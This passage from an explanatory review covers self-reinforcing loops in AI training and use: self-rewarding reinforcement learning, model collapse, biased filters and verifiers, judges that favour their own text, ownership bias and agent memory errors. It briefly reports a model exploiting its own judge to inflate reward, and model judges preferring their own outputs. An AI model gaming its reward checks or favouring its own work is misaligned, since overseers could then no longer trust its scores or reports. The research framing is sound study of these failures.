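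They also replaced correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science when 70% of the problems had these wrong answers. Llama models got worse once half the problems had them, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles. In mathematics, the Llama model earned nearly the same training reward regardless of how many answers were wrong, so it could fit wrong answers almost as easily as right ones.

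Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one of the models that failed, was also one of the five that Wilson and colleagues tested. Its vote update had pointed in the correct direction, so good alignment at the first step is evidently not enough. Results also vary with the training problems. In figures that Wilson and colleagues compiled from earlier work, the same model rose from 56.2% to 59.1% with majority votes, compared with 60.4% with correct answers.

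Rahman and colleagues trace the difference to the models' reasoning before reinforcement learning begins. In mathematics, the Llama model often reached the right answer through steps that did not support it. After the researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama on 43,500 problems with full written reasoning, majority voting produced modest gains. The gains were much larger when they also trained the model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning on the final solutions alone did not work. The researchers had kept only reasoning that ended in a correct answer, so the loop succeeded here only after substantial outside help.

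### The case for online self-certainty

The self-certainty score can come from the model's current version at each step ("online") or from a frozen copy. Zhao and colleagues favour the measure because models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar problems and because it is less prone than entropy to reward long answers. They also argue that a model can raise its score by writing more detailed reasoning, which may improve the answer.

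An experiment by Wilson and colleagues suggests why the scorer should be updated along with the model. They took majority-vote labels from a frozen copy of the original model, and these were almost as accurate as labels from the current model, with 33% of the majorities correct instead of 35%. But the frozen copy's labels produced only 63% of the correct step, while the current model's labels produced 98%.

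The evidence on stability is mixed. In He and colleagues' tests, self-certainty was the reward least sensitive to the training settings and the only one for which a KL penalty prevented collapse, although its gains were small. Zhao and colleagues also used a KL penalty. But Rahman and colleagues report failures that show this stability does not extend to every model and subject. The direction of the update also varies between models. After adjustment for solution length, its corrected cosine with the correct update was 0.94 to 0.97 on Qwen models and only 0.76 to 0.79 on two Llama models. Because a reward that favours confident answers makes the same kind of error on every problem, the errors do not cancel.

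### Models that write their own questions

Some systems close the loop further by also generating the questions. In R-Zero, a 2025 system that He and colleagues describe, one model writes mathematics problems and another solves them, training on the answers it gives most often. The first model gets the highest reward when the solver is about 50% confident, and loses reward for writing repetitive problems.

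The solver learns the most per attempt from questions at that level. If a share $p$ of the solutions earn the reward, the variance of the reward is $p(1-p)$, which is greatest at $p = 1/2$. But the labels on these questions are unreliable. Even a perfectly calibrated solver would be right on only half of the questions where its top answer has 50% confidence, and an overconfident one would do worse. As the solver becomes surer of the old questions, the writer has to find new ones that split its answers, so more training doesn't necessarily make the labels more accurate. Voting also produces an answer for badly posed questions that have none.

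According to the cancellation account, a system like this could still improve with half of its labels wrong, provided the questions were varied enough for the errors to differ. The penalty for repetition helps vary the questions. It cannot help if the writer's questions keep exposing a misconception the solver has, because the solver's answers to those questions may well be split.

Absolute Zero, another system from 2025, generates programming tasks and runs the code to determine the correct results. The model still chooses what to practise, but running the code provides an outside check on each answer.

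He and colleagues tested an intermediate arrangement on puzzles that ask for an arithmetic expression with a given value. The model wrote an expression and then, given a second prompt, judged whether it was correct. This was not an outside check, but checking a sum is much easier than finding one. The reward became less accurate around step 200 as the model exploited its own judge, then recovered, while the share of puzzles the model really solved kept rising. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of two wordings of the judging prompt. A version tuned to follow instructions succeeded with both, improving from just over 60% to more than 80%.

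## Training successive generations on generated and filtered data

A closed loop can also run through a chain of models when engineers train each new model on text or images from the previous one. Random sampling errors then build up from one generation to the next and can cause model collapse, even if nobody filters the data or rewards a model for agreeing with itself.

### A normal distribution fitted to its own samples

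A single measurement, such as adult height, can show how this works. The first model is the true normal distribution, with mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$. A program draws $n$ values from it and fits a second normal distribution by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those values most probable. It then draws $n$ values from the second distribution, fits a third, and so on.

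The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the values from their own mean. Values lie closer to their own mean than to the mean of the distribution they came from, so the fitted variance is too small on average, by a factor of $1-1/n$. The fitted mean also misses the previous mean, by an amount whose expected square is the previous variance divided by $n$. After $t$ generations,

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2]=\left(1-\frac1n\right)^t\sigma_0^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}[(\mu_t-\mu_0)^2]=\left[1-\left(1-\frac1n\right)^t\right]\sigma_0^2.$$

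The model's expected variance and the expected squared error of its mean always add up to $\sigma_0^2$, so the error grows by the amount of variance the model loses. For $n=100$, both equal half the original variance after about 69 generations.

The model's distribution therefore narrows, implying more precision, while its mean drifts. If it has half the original variance and its mean is off by 0.71 original standard deviations, a typical error at that point, its 95% range covers only 73% of real values. Rare values are affected most. About 1 real value in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. With half the variance, the model would produce values that far out about once in 45,000 draws, even if its mean had not moved.

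The variance of a typical chain shrinks faster than the expected variance, because a few chains happen to keep a lot of variance and raise the average. For $n=100$, the median chain has lost half its variance after about 34 generations and three quarters after 69.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ when fitting the variance keeps it from shrinking on average but does not prevent collapse. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem that, in this case, the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1 and the expected squared distance from the true distribution grows without limit. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. The product of these factors usually shrinks towards zero, but a few very large products keep the average constant.

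### Fluent text with wrong facts

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) is the best-known work on model collapse. As *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (Keisha, Wu and colleagues, 2025) summarises it, language models retrained on their predecessors' outputs concentrate on common patterns and drop improbable words, until they produce nearly the same output whatever the input. One cause is sampling error. Others are that a model may be unable to represent the data exactly and that training tends to favour patterns that are easy to learn.

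Keisha and colleagues then tested how factual knowledge changes from one generation to the next. They fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on encyclopedia text for up to 14 generations, with a quarter, half or all of the text coming from the previous generation's model. They tested each generation on 500 questions about history, geography, religion and general facts.

At first, accuracy fell while the answers stayed well formed. When trained only on generated text, the model later became incoherent and scored close to chance. The table tracks its answers to one multiple-choice question about ancient India and the probability it gave each answer.

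| Generation | A quarter generated | Half generated | All generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wrong, 0.772 | Wrong, 0.772 | Wrong, 0.772 |
| 1 | Right, 0.938 | Right, 0.950 | Right, 0.815 |
| 2 | Right, 0.966 | Right, 0.952 | Wrong, 0.813 |
| 4 | Right, 0.996 | Right, 0.875 | Unrelated text, 0.563 |
| 6 | Right, 0.994 | Wrong, 0.901 | Unrelated text, 0.089 |
| 11 | Wrong, 0.857 | Wrong, 0.981 | Gibberish, 0.001 |

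When half the training text was generated, the model ended up with higher confidence in a wrong answer than it had ever had in the right one. When all the text was generated, the model's confidence and language both collapsed, which makes the failure easy to notice. These results come from a single question that the researchers chose as an illustration, and the original model also answered it incorrectly.

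The timing also depended on the type of prompt. When half the training text was generated, prompts with worked examples failed on American history by generation 6, while prompts for a short answer kept accuracy above chance until about generation 8. Training on text about world religions slowed the decline on questions about that subject from 0.84 percentage points per generation to 0.05. The researchers used one small model, so these figures don't predict when a larger one would fail.

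### Keeping the real data

In the chain of normal distributions, every generation discards the earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied what happens if engineers instead keep the real data and add each generation's output to it. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), their experiments showed that accumulating data this way prevents collapse in several kinds of model, including language models and image generators.

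The normal distribution shows why. Start with $n$ real values, add $n$ generated values each time, and fit the next model to the whole pool. The batch that arrives at step $t$ makes up only $1/t$ of the pool, so it moves the pool's mean by only $1/t$ of its own sampling error. Counting the real sample as step 1, the expected squared error of the mean approaches roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_0^2}{n}\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\cdots\right)=\frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{\sigma_0^2}{n}.$$

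For $n=100$ this is 1.6% of the original variance. The exact result, which Qiao and colleagues take from Kazdan and colleagues (2025), is that the expected variance settles at a fraction

$$\alpha_n=\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt n)}{\pi/\sqrt n}$$

of its original value, or 98.4% for $n=100$. The chain that replaces its data loses half of its expected variance in 69 generations, and this one never loses more than 1.6%.

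Accumulation works here even though the real values' share of the pool falls to 1 in 70 after 69 additions. But the pool keeps growing, and so does the training needed to fit it.

Without the old data, sample sizes would have to grow much faster. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier result that treats the model's parameters as taking a random walk, with steps that shrink as the samples get larger. To keep the walk from drifting away, the sample size must grow faster than linearly with the number of generations. If generation $t$ used $100t^2$ values, the mean's expected squared error would again stay near 1.6% of the original variance, but generation 69 would need 476,100 values, compared with 6,900 in the accumulating pool at that step. Han and colleagues propose a filter that would make such growth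 unnecessary, but they train it on examples that a person or machine has already labelled as good or bad.

### How likely collapse is in practice

Researchers still disagree about how much these results matter outside the laboratory, and partly about what "model collapse" means. In a 2025 position paper, *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the literature has several conflicting definitions. They also argue that the most catastrophic forecasts often depend on unrealistic assumptions, such as the complete deletion of real data.

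Bertrand and colleagues (2024) found that repeated training stays stable if the share of generated data is small. But *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a theorem on "strong model collapse", under which as little as 0.1% of generated data can stop a model from improving. Both findings can be true because stability means that errors don't grow without limit over the generations, while strong collapse means that adding more data no longer reduces the error that remains. For example, if 1% of the values in a sample come from a source that reads 5 units too high, the average settles 0.05 units too high as the sample grows, so the error stays small and bounded but never disappears.

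Reviews from 2026 differ in emphasis. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on generated data and warns that even a small proportion of such data can cause it. *Context Collapse* concludes that careful accumulation can avoid catastrophic outcomes, but that generated data still hinders improvement.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, add that accumulation protects a model only under certain mathematical conditions. They study an earlier step, in which a program selects the variables most closely related to the outcome before anyone fits a model. Their data had 71 observations, each with 4,088 gene-expression measurements. As each generation's model labelled the data for the next, the program selected increasingly different genes. Fitting the final model to real labels did not repair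 the damage, because the model could not use genes the program had already dropped.

Old human writing remains available online, so complete replacement describes the web poorly. The term better describes a company that deletes its original records, or a specialised field where generated text quickly outnumbers a small stock of real text. In these cases, the question is whether a filter can make up for the missing data.

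### What a filter must get right

Engineers rarely train on everything a model generates. They usually filter it first, with a grammar checker, a second model or human reviewers. Suppose a filter keeps a share $s$ of the right answers and a share $f$ of the wrong ones, and the next model gives right answers as often as they appear in the filtered data. If $p$ is the current share of right answers and $p'$ the next, then

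$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{s}{f}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Each round of training multiplies the odds of a right answer by $s/f$, where $s$ and $f$ are the shares of right and wrong answers that the filter keeps. If a model starts out right 60% of the time, a ratio of 2 raises that to 75% after one round and 86% after two. A ratio of one half lowers it to 43%, 27% and 16% after one, two and three rounds. If the question has only two possible answers, the model then gives the wrong one with growing confidence, 57%, 73% and 84% of the time.

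A filter's effect on accuracy depends on the ratio of the share of right answers it keeps to the share of wrong answers it keeps. A strict filter that keeps 2% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones has the same effect as a lenient one that keeps 90% and 45%. The ratio can differ between questions. If it is 2 on four fifths of them and one half on the rest, average accuracy rises from 60% to 77% in three rounds and eventually approaches 80%. Confidence approaches 100% on every question, including the fifth that the model eventually almost always gets wrong.

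In this calculation, a constant ratio just above 1 eventually leads to perfect accuracy, and a ratio just below 1 leads to complete failure. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) reports a similarly sharp transition for a classification problem. Yi, Liu and colleagues object in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) that this work treats mistakes in the generated data as random label noise, whereas a model's mistakes depend on what it has already learned.

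### Verifiers with a bias

Yi and colleagues studied a linear regression, which predicts an outcome $y$ from inputs $x$ using coefficients $\theta^\star$. Their verifier has an approximate idea of the coefficients, centred on $\theta_c$, and accepts a generated example if

$$|y-x^\top\theta_c|\le r\lVert x\rVert+\sigma_c.$$

The constant $\sigma_c$ allows for noise in the outcome, and a smaller $r$ makes the verifier stricter. The distance between $\theta_c$ and $\theta^\star$ is the verifier's bias.

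In a single round, filtering removes examples that reflect accidents in the original sample, which makes the new estimate less variable, but it also pulls the estimate towards $\theta_c$. If the bias is small and enough examples pass the filter, the new estimate is better than the one from real data alone.

Over many rounds, the pull towards $\theta_c$ takes over. Yi and colleagues prove that for some retraining procedures there is a number $\rho$ between 0 and 1 such that, after $k$ rounds,

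$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\theta^k-\theta_c\rVert^2\le\rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\theta^0-\theta_c\rVert^2+d\sigma^2\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{\rho^{2(k-j)-1}}{n_j},$$

where $d$ is the number of coefficients, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $n_j$ is the number of accepted examples per direction in round $j$. The first term is the remaining influence of the starting estimate, which fades. The sum is sampling error, which also vanishes if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. The estimate then converges to the verifier's centre, whether or not the centre is right. A stricter verifier only gets it there sooner.

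A simplified case with one coefficient shows how early improvement can mislead. The true value is 1.0, the starting estimate is 0.5, the verifier's centre is 1.3, and each round moves the estimate a fifth of the remaining distance towards that centre. After four rounds the estimate is 0.97, so the error has fallen from 0.5 to 0.03, and engineers who stopped testing then would conclude that the loop works. After ten rounds the estimate is 1.21, and it then approaches 1.3.

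Yi and colleagues confirmed the regression results in simulations and then tested larger systems. In one test, they trained an image generator on 500 real images of handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times, each time on the 10% of its outputs that a second network rated most realistic. They measured image quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower scores are better. The best filtered model reached an FID of 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the images degraded severely.

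The verifier in that test had trained on all 60,000 real images, so the generator indirectly learned from 120 times as much real data as it had started with. Verifiers trained on less data led to an early plateau or a decline.

They also fine-tuned a small language model for 15 rounds on its own news summaries, keeping only the one-eighth that shared the most words with human-written summaries. Scores rose and then levelled off. Without the filter, scores fluctuated around their starting level, so the unfiltered loop did not cause collapse within 15 rounds.

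### The "Anti-Ouroboros" claim

Adapala (2025), in *The Anti-Ouroboros Effect*, makes the stronger claim that selective feedback reverses collapse and makes a language model improve when trained on its own output. A model with 2 billion parameters summarised scientific articles for five generations. In each generation, Adapala fine-tuned it on all 100 of its new summaries, on a random subset, or on those that passed a quality filter. Adapala scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary's wording follows a reference text.

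After five generations, the model trained with the filter scored 0.1746, the same as the original model. The paper reports a 6.6% gain for the filter because it measures from 0.1638, the score to which the filtered model had dropped after its first generation. It measures the losses of 3.5% with all summaries and 4.2% with the random subset from the original 0.1746.

The filter may still have prevented a decline, since the other two versions ended at 0.1684 and 0.1672. Two other measures of quality rose slightly with the filter, one from 0.855 to 0.858 and the other from −0.350 to −0.342. In a small blind test, two people rated the factuality of the filtered model's summaries at 4.5 out of 5 and the unfiltered model's at 3.8. They did not rate the original model's summaries, so the test did not measure improvement over that model.

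Other details weaken the evidence. The test set had only 50 articles, and the stated margin of error of about 0.0015 would require scores on individual articles to vary by only about 0.005, which seems implausibly small. The filter was supposed to let through a few poor summaries, with a probability of 1 minus the model's recent average score. With scores around 0.17, that formula gives 83%, so either the formula is a misprint or the filter let most poor summaries through.

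Even if the benefit is real, it came from an outside check, because ROUGE-L compares each summary with a reference text. Adapala's other experiment is consistent with this explanation. A simple digit classifier that retrained on its own labels fell from 90% to 57% accuracy in ten rounds, while a version that looked up known correct labels finished at 94.6%.

### Filtering by the model's own confidence

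*Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that recursive training makes errors grow exponentially unless there is enough real data. It also shows that a model can prevent collapse by using its internal confidence to filter its outputs, without external validation.

Fu and colleagues filter answers differently from Sumit and colleagues, whose results seem to conflict with theirs. Fu and colleagues use a fixed base model to score several candidate answers to each question. Sumit and colleagues used the current model's confidence in a single answer, and found that training on the more confident half of the model's answers made it more overconfident than training on a random half.

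A filter that keeps answers in proportion to a model's confidence in them can make each generation favour the same answer more strongly, even if that answer is wrong. Suppose the original model favours one of two answers at 60%. If the original model scores the answers in every round, each round multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the favoured answer rises to 69%, 77% and then 84%. If the current model scores its own answers, each round squares the odds, and the favoured answer rises to 69%, 84% and then 96%. Keeping the scorer fixed slows this rise but doesn't stop it.

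A fixed base model can help prevent collapse because it retains what it learned from real data. It can reject errors that appeared only in later generations, but it cannot correct the mistakes it started with.

### Selecting against a narrow reference

A filter that compares generated data with real data can still do harm if the real data covers only part of the subject. Qiao and colleagues give the example of a hospital that cannot share records. It judges generated records by how closely they resemble those of its own patients, so it tends to reject realistic records of conditions it rarely sees.

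They prove that accumulating data no longer prevents collapse if the filter favours outputs close to a fixed target. The mean moves to the target and the variance falls to zero. For example, if the target is the true mean and the filter keeps the middle half of the generated values, the kept values have only 14% of the variance. If each generation replaces the last, the variance falls to 14%, 2% and 0.3% of the original over three generations. If the data accumulate in equal batches, the variance takes ten rounds to fall to 14% and a hundred to fall to 2%. Accumulation only slows the loss, because each new batch has less variance than the pool it joins.

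The researchers also trained image generators for ten rounds. They started from a generator that had learned from real images, but left those images out of the later training pool. In each round they selected a quarter of the generated images, in most cases using a small and unbalanced set of real images as the reference. The table gives the final FID (lower is better).

| How they selected images | Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | Objects and animals (STL-10) | Faces (CelebA) |
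|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 106 | 95 | 96 |
| Closest to the centres of groups among the generated images | 102 | 89 | 87 |
| Closest to the average of the reference images | 116 | 111 | 87 |
| Best match to the variation among the reference images | 115 | 131 | 92 |
| Closest to a reference that combined ten sets | 71 | 65 | 69 |

Both methods that relied on the unbalanced reference did worse than random selection on objects and animals, but better on faces, which resemble one another enough that even a poor sample is informative. When the reference contained only aeroplanes, the other nine kinds of image quickly became rarer in the training set. The combined reference drew on all ten sets of real images without pooling the images themselves. It did best throughout, so much of the damage came from each set's narrow coverage.

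### Selection by human preference

People also filter generated data when they share the pictures they like or pick the better of two answers. Ferbach and colleagues analysed this in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024). According to Yi and colleagues' summary, repeated curation drives a model towards the outputs with the highest reward, so the average reward reaches its maximum but diversity collapses.

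Even a weak user preference compounds over successive rounds of training. If users keep one style of picture 5% more often than another, its odds against the other style grow by 5% per round. Starting from an even split, it makes up 95% of the pictures after 60 rounds. Pictures only lose variety this way, but when users choose between factual answers, their preferences act as a verifier, so the formula for right and wrong answers applies. If they keep a popular misconception 5% more often than the correct answer, the model will eventually state the misconception with near certainty.

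### Models that favour their own text

Developers often use a language model as the judge because human ratings are expensive. Such judges tend to prefer their own text, which researchers call self-preference bias. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes earlier evidence that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 can recognise their own writing to some extent, and that models that recognise it better also favour it more. Other work it cites found that when a model repeatedly revises its own answers, the text reads more smoothly but the bias grows stronger.

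Replacing the judge with a different model may not remove the bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which judges favoured models from the same family or models that behave similarly. Researchers have also linked this preference to how predictable a text is to the judge. Such a judge would favour familiar phrasing even if it could not tell where the text came from.

In a training loop, this bias does most harm where the judge shares the generator's mistakes. Suppose a judge normally keeps right answers three times as often as wrong ones, but is four times as likely to keep any answer it would have given itself. On a misconception they share, it keeps right answers only 0.75 times as often as wrong ones, so each round strengthens the error. Where the judge's own answer is right, it keeps right answers 12 times as often as wrong ones. The judge could therefore improve the model's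 average accuracy while entrenching the errors they share.

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, so this preference is not always a bias. On tasks with known solutions, researchers can count how often a judge picks its own answer when that answer is wrong and a rival's is right. *Who Judges Matters* cites work that uses such tasks to separate harmful self-preference from a correct judgement of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) studies open-ended tasks, which have no answer key for separating the two.

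## Outputs that return through context, memory and search

A closed loop can form without training. Before a language model writes, it reads text called its context, which can include its own earlier outputs. These may come from the same conversation, notes saved during earlier tasks, or web pages that someone wrote with the model's help. The model's parameters stay fixed, so the loop acts only through the text.

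### Answers in the same conversation

In a chat, a program marks each part of the context as the user's or the assistant's, so the model reads its previous answers under its own label. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this label changes a model's confidence. They gave six models multiple-choice questions and inserted each of the four options as the answer, once in the assistant's turn and once in the user's. They measured the model's confidence in each inserted option in three ways. The table shows the average increase in confidence and expected calibration error (ECE) when the answer was in the assistant's turn rather than the user's.

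| Measure of confidence | Rise in confidence | Rise in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" when the prompt asks if the answer is correct | 15.8 points | 0.098 |
| Percentage the model states | 18.1 points | 0.179 |
| Choice on a scale from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 0.261 |

The paper's headline figure of up to 26% higher confidence is an average across models on the most affected measure, where the gap ranged from 2.5 points for the larger Llama model to 46 for the larger Qwen model. GPT-5.2 had gaps of 8 to 22 points. The bias also appeared in school mathematics, in questions about common misconceptions and in questions without listed options.

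Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. They suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that it was confident in that answer. This inference would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer, but here the researchers supplied it. The effect resembles double counting, because labelling the answer as the model's own raises confidence without adding evidence.

The proposed remedy is to copy the model's answer into a user's message before asking how confident the model is. This needs no retraining and reduced the ECE by the amounts in the table, but it did not remove the overconfidence. A model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the total averaged 198% to 315% when the answers were in the assistant's turn and 135% to 243% when they were in the user's.

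The two prompts also differed slightly in wording, with one asking about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", so the label may not explain the whole gap. The experiment measured confidence directly but only at a single step, so it did not test whether confidence keeps rising as a conversation goes on. A loop could form if a program asked a model to check its work in the same conversation and revise only the answers it doubted, because inflated confidence would leave wrong answers unrevised.

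### Notes that an agent writes for itself

An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by running programs or moving through a simulated house. Many agents save notes for later attempts. In Reflexion, a method from 2023, an agent that fails a task writes an explanation of what went wrong and reads it before trying again.

In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined logs of a Reflexion agent that ran on GPT-3.5 and had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 simulated household tasks. Each attempt began with a correct statement of the task. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its notes were about a tomato and a microwave. Dixit and colleagues call this memory confabulation, in which the agent stores a false account of the task and keeps acting on it.

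To detect it from logs, they defined the Reflection Repetition Rate,

$$\text{RRR}=\frac{\text{notes after the first that nearly copy an earlier note}}{\text{all notes}-1}.$$

A near copy is a note whose text similarity to an earlier one is at least 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. If an agent writes six notes and four of the last five are near copies, its near-copy rate is 0.8. The researchers call an agent's notes on a task frozen when this rate is 0.5 or more. The agent wrote notes on 50 tasks, and its notes were frozen on 16 of them. None of the 121 notes on those tasks named the right object.

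Repetition rate and number of attempts had a rank correlation of 0.81. Part of this correlation is automatic, because an agent that succeeds early writes few notes and has little chance to repeat itself. Hard tasks could also cause both the repetition and the failures. Dixit and colleagues therefore reran the 16 tasks and erased the notes before every attempt. The agent solved two of them on the first attempt, after needing seven and eight attempts with its notes. It failed each of the other 14 ten times in a row, so false notes were not the only obstacle on those tasks.

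The comparison is also inconsistent. The paper counts the original agent as solving none of the 16 tasks within ten attempts, yet lists solving times below ten for 12 of them. If those times are right, the agent solved more tasks with its false notes than with no notes.

The mistake about the task also seems specific to the older model. When the researchers used GPT-4o-mini instead, all 142 notes named the right object. The agent still solved only two of the 16 tasks, and repetition persisted at an average rate of 0.53, compared with 0.64 for GPT-3.5. The study did not measure the agent's confidence.

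This loop was only partly closed, because the simulator reported every failure. But it did not identify the mistake, so the agent had to invent an explanation, which it then stored. In programming tasks, where a failed test shows which output was wrong, only 4 of 23 problems had frozen notes.

Dixit and colleagues gave the household agent similar detail. A program listed the actions that had no effect, and the agent wrote its notes from that list. The agent then named the right object in 86% of its notes, its repetition rate fell to 0.10, and it solved three of the 16 tasks. The new prompt also restated the task, which alone could explain why the notes named the right object.

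### Errors that survive deletion

Deleting a false note from an agent's memory may not remove the error, because the agent can relearn it from records of its own actions. Suppose an agent stores the mistaken rule that it must heat a mug before washing it, and follows the rule in its next ten tasks. Someone then deletes the rule but keeps the records of those tasks. When the agent next searches its records for lessons, it finds ten cases of heating the mug first and may write the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction.

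They split the risk in one round of rule-writing into three parts. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent draws on records it made with a suspect rule in view, $\alpha$ the probability that its new rule is then suspect too, and $\eta$ the probability that it stores that new rule. The probability that all three happen is

$$q\,\alpha\,\eta.$$

With values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, this is 18%. The formula shows where a remedy can act, but it does not predict that errors grow from round to round. Deleting the old rule does not change $q$ if the agent keeps using the old records.

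Wang and colleagues propose setting $\eta$ to zero. Their agent stores only its actions and their results, writes new guidance when a task needs it, and discards that guidance afterwards. An error can still return through the records, but the agent never stores it as a rule. After ten rounds of 50 training tasks, they compared this agent with one that keeps its guidance. The table shows the percentage of new tasks that each solved, along with the result for an agent without memory.

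| Model and tasks | No memory | Guidance kept | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household | 29.3 | 26.7 | 54.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 33.3 | 34.0 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 70.4 | 92.7 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 36.0 | 47.3 | 54.0 |

Keeping the guidance cancelled the whole benefit of memory for Llama. Qwen lost only 3 to 7 points by keeping it and still did much better than with no memory.

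The evidence that reproduced errors caused these losses is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged a stored rule if the agent succeeded less often on the tasks where it retrieved that rule. In most of the six settings they examined, rules that descended from a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points. But an agent may retrieve certain rules mainly on hard tasks, and their descendants too. Both would then be flagged even if neither contained an error.

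Two smaller tests also complicate the explanation. On 30 tasks in another environment, correct rules raised Qwen's success from 23% to 40%, while deliberately wrong ones lowered it only to 20%. In the shopping tasks, GPT-5.5 screened each new rule before the agent stored it. For an agent that relied on stored rules, screening raised success from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the agent that discards its guidance was given the screened rules, its success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Stored rules can evidently do harm even after another model has screened them, perhaps because they fit a new task less well than fresh guidance does. None of these tests measured confidence.

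### Erasing one false belief

A more direct way to test a note is to remove it and change nothing else. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents on a simulated island for 30 hours. The agents had text files for notes and no assigned goal. The researchers then gave them four one-hour tasks.

One agent had falsely recorded in its files that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. The researchers erased every mention of this belief and compared the edited agent with the original over five runs of each task. The edited agent built significantly taller towers. An agent that believes placing fails has little reason to try it, so it doesn't see the results that would correct the belief.

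An improvement after erasing a note does not prove that the note was false. Another agent had correctly recorded that a block flies higher if the agent throws it while jumping. Without that note, the agent took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the island's highest point, but it got more objects up there in an hour. Cloos and colleagues think the agent switched to carrying and placing objects, which is slower but more reliable.

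The agents' notes generally helped them. Agents with 30 hours of experience got an average of 10.3 objects onto the highest point, compared with 3.5 for agents with empty files. Some agents also corrected their own mistakes. One had recorded as fact that a certain rock could not be placed, then later tried again from higher up and succeeded. But two experienced agents built towers only four blocks high, shorter than any built by an agent without notes.

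Cloos and colleagues could recognise the false belief because they had designed the simulator. Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, try to identify misleading memories by measuring how a model's internal activations shift when the question changes. Their method separated faithful from false memories with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.97 across their main tests. Those tests used memories that suit one setting but mislead in another, such as American driving habits in Britain, so they do not show that the method would catch errors an agent wrote into its own memory.

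### Storing beliefs with probabilities

A note such as "the payment service is broken" leaves no room for doubt. If the service was only busy, an agent that reads the note will avoid it and never find out. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, propose storing several possible explanations, each with its own probability, and showing all of them to the agent. When an observation supports an explanation with strength $\Delta$, its probability rises from $p$ to

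$$p'=\min\bigl(1-(1-p)(1-\Delta),\;0.99\bigr).$$

This formula, called noisy-OR, treats every supporting observation as a separate reason to believe an explanation. If an explanation starts at a probability of 0.7 and the agent counts three more observations, each with a strength of 0.7, the probability rises to 0.91, then 0.97, then the ceiling of 0.99. It would rise just as much if those three observations were only the agent's own note coming back to it, so keeping alternatives in view does not prevent double counting.

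Contrary evidence can instead lower confidence too far. When an observation supports a competing explanation, confidence in the old one drops to 0.25, however well supported it was. For an explanation at 0.99, Bayes' rule would justify such a drop only if the observation were about 300 times as likely under the alternative. This reset makes it hard for a false belief to become permanent, but it also means a single misleading observation can undermine a well-supported explanation. Liao and colleagues describe the stored values as confidence scores for ranking and updating, not as calibrated probabilities.

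The scores did help with ranking. In long conversations, the true explanation had the highest score in 88% of cases once evidence had accumulated. On household tasks, the agent succeeded 59.9% of the time with half of the available experience in memory, compared with 54.0% for the best rival method and 28.7% for a version that stored single conclusions. When the researchers planted false conclusions in memory, the agent corrected nearly twice as many as the single-conclusion version did. None of these results measure how well calibrated the scores were.

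### Generated pages in search results

A model's outputs can also return to it through web search. Many chatbots search for relevant pages and add them to the context before answering, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. If someone has published an article based on the model's earlier answer, the search may return that article as a source.

Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated this with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. For each question, they began with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited. The model wrote ten answers from those pages and then expanded one or more of them into online articles. These articles joined or replaced the original pages, and the next round began. The researchers ran three versions:

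| Version | What happens in each round | Maximum rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Replace all | Generated articles replace every page | 10 |
| Replace one | One generated article replaces one original page | 20 |
| Search | One generated article joins a pool, and a search tool selects ten passages from it | 30 |

Of 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (80%) ended in collapse, meaning that the model gave essentially the same answer every time. In one experiment, the share of answer pairs that were paraphrases of each other rose from 22% at the start to 89% at the end. Control runs without generated articles never collapsed.

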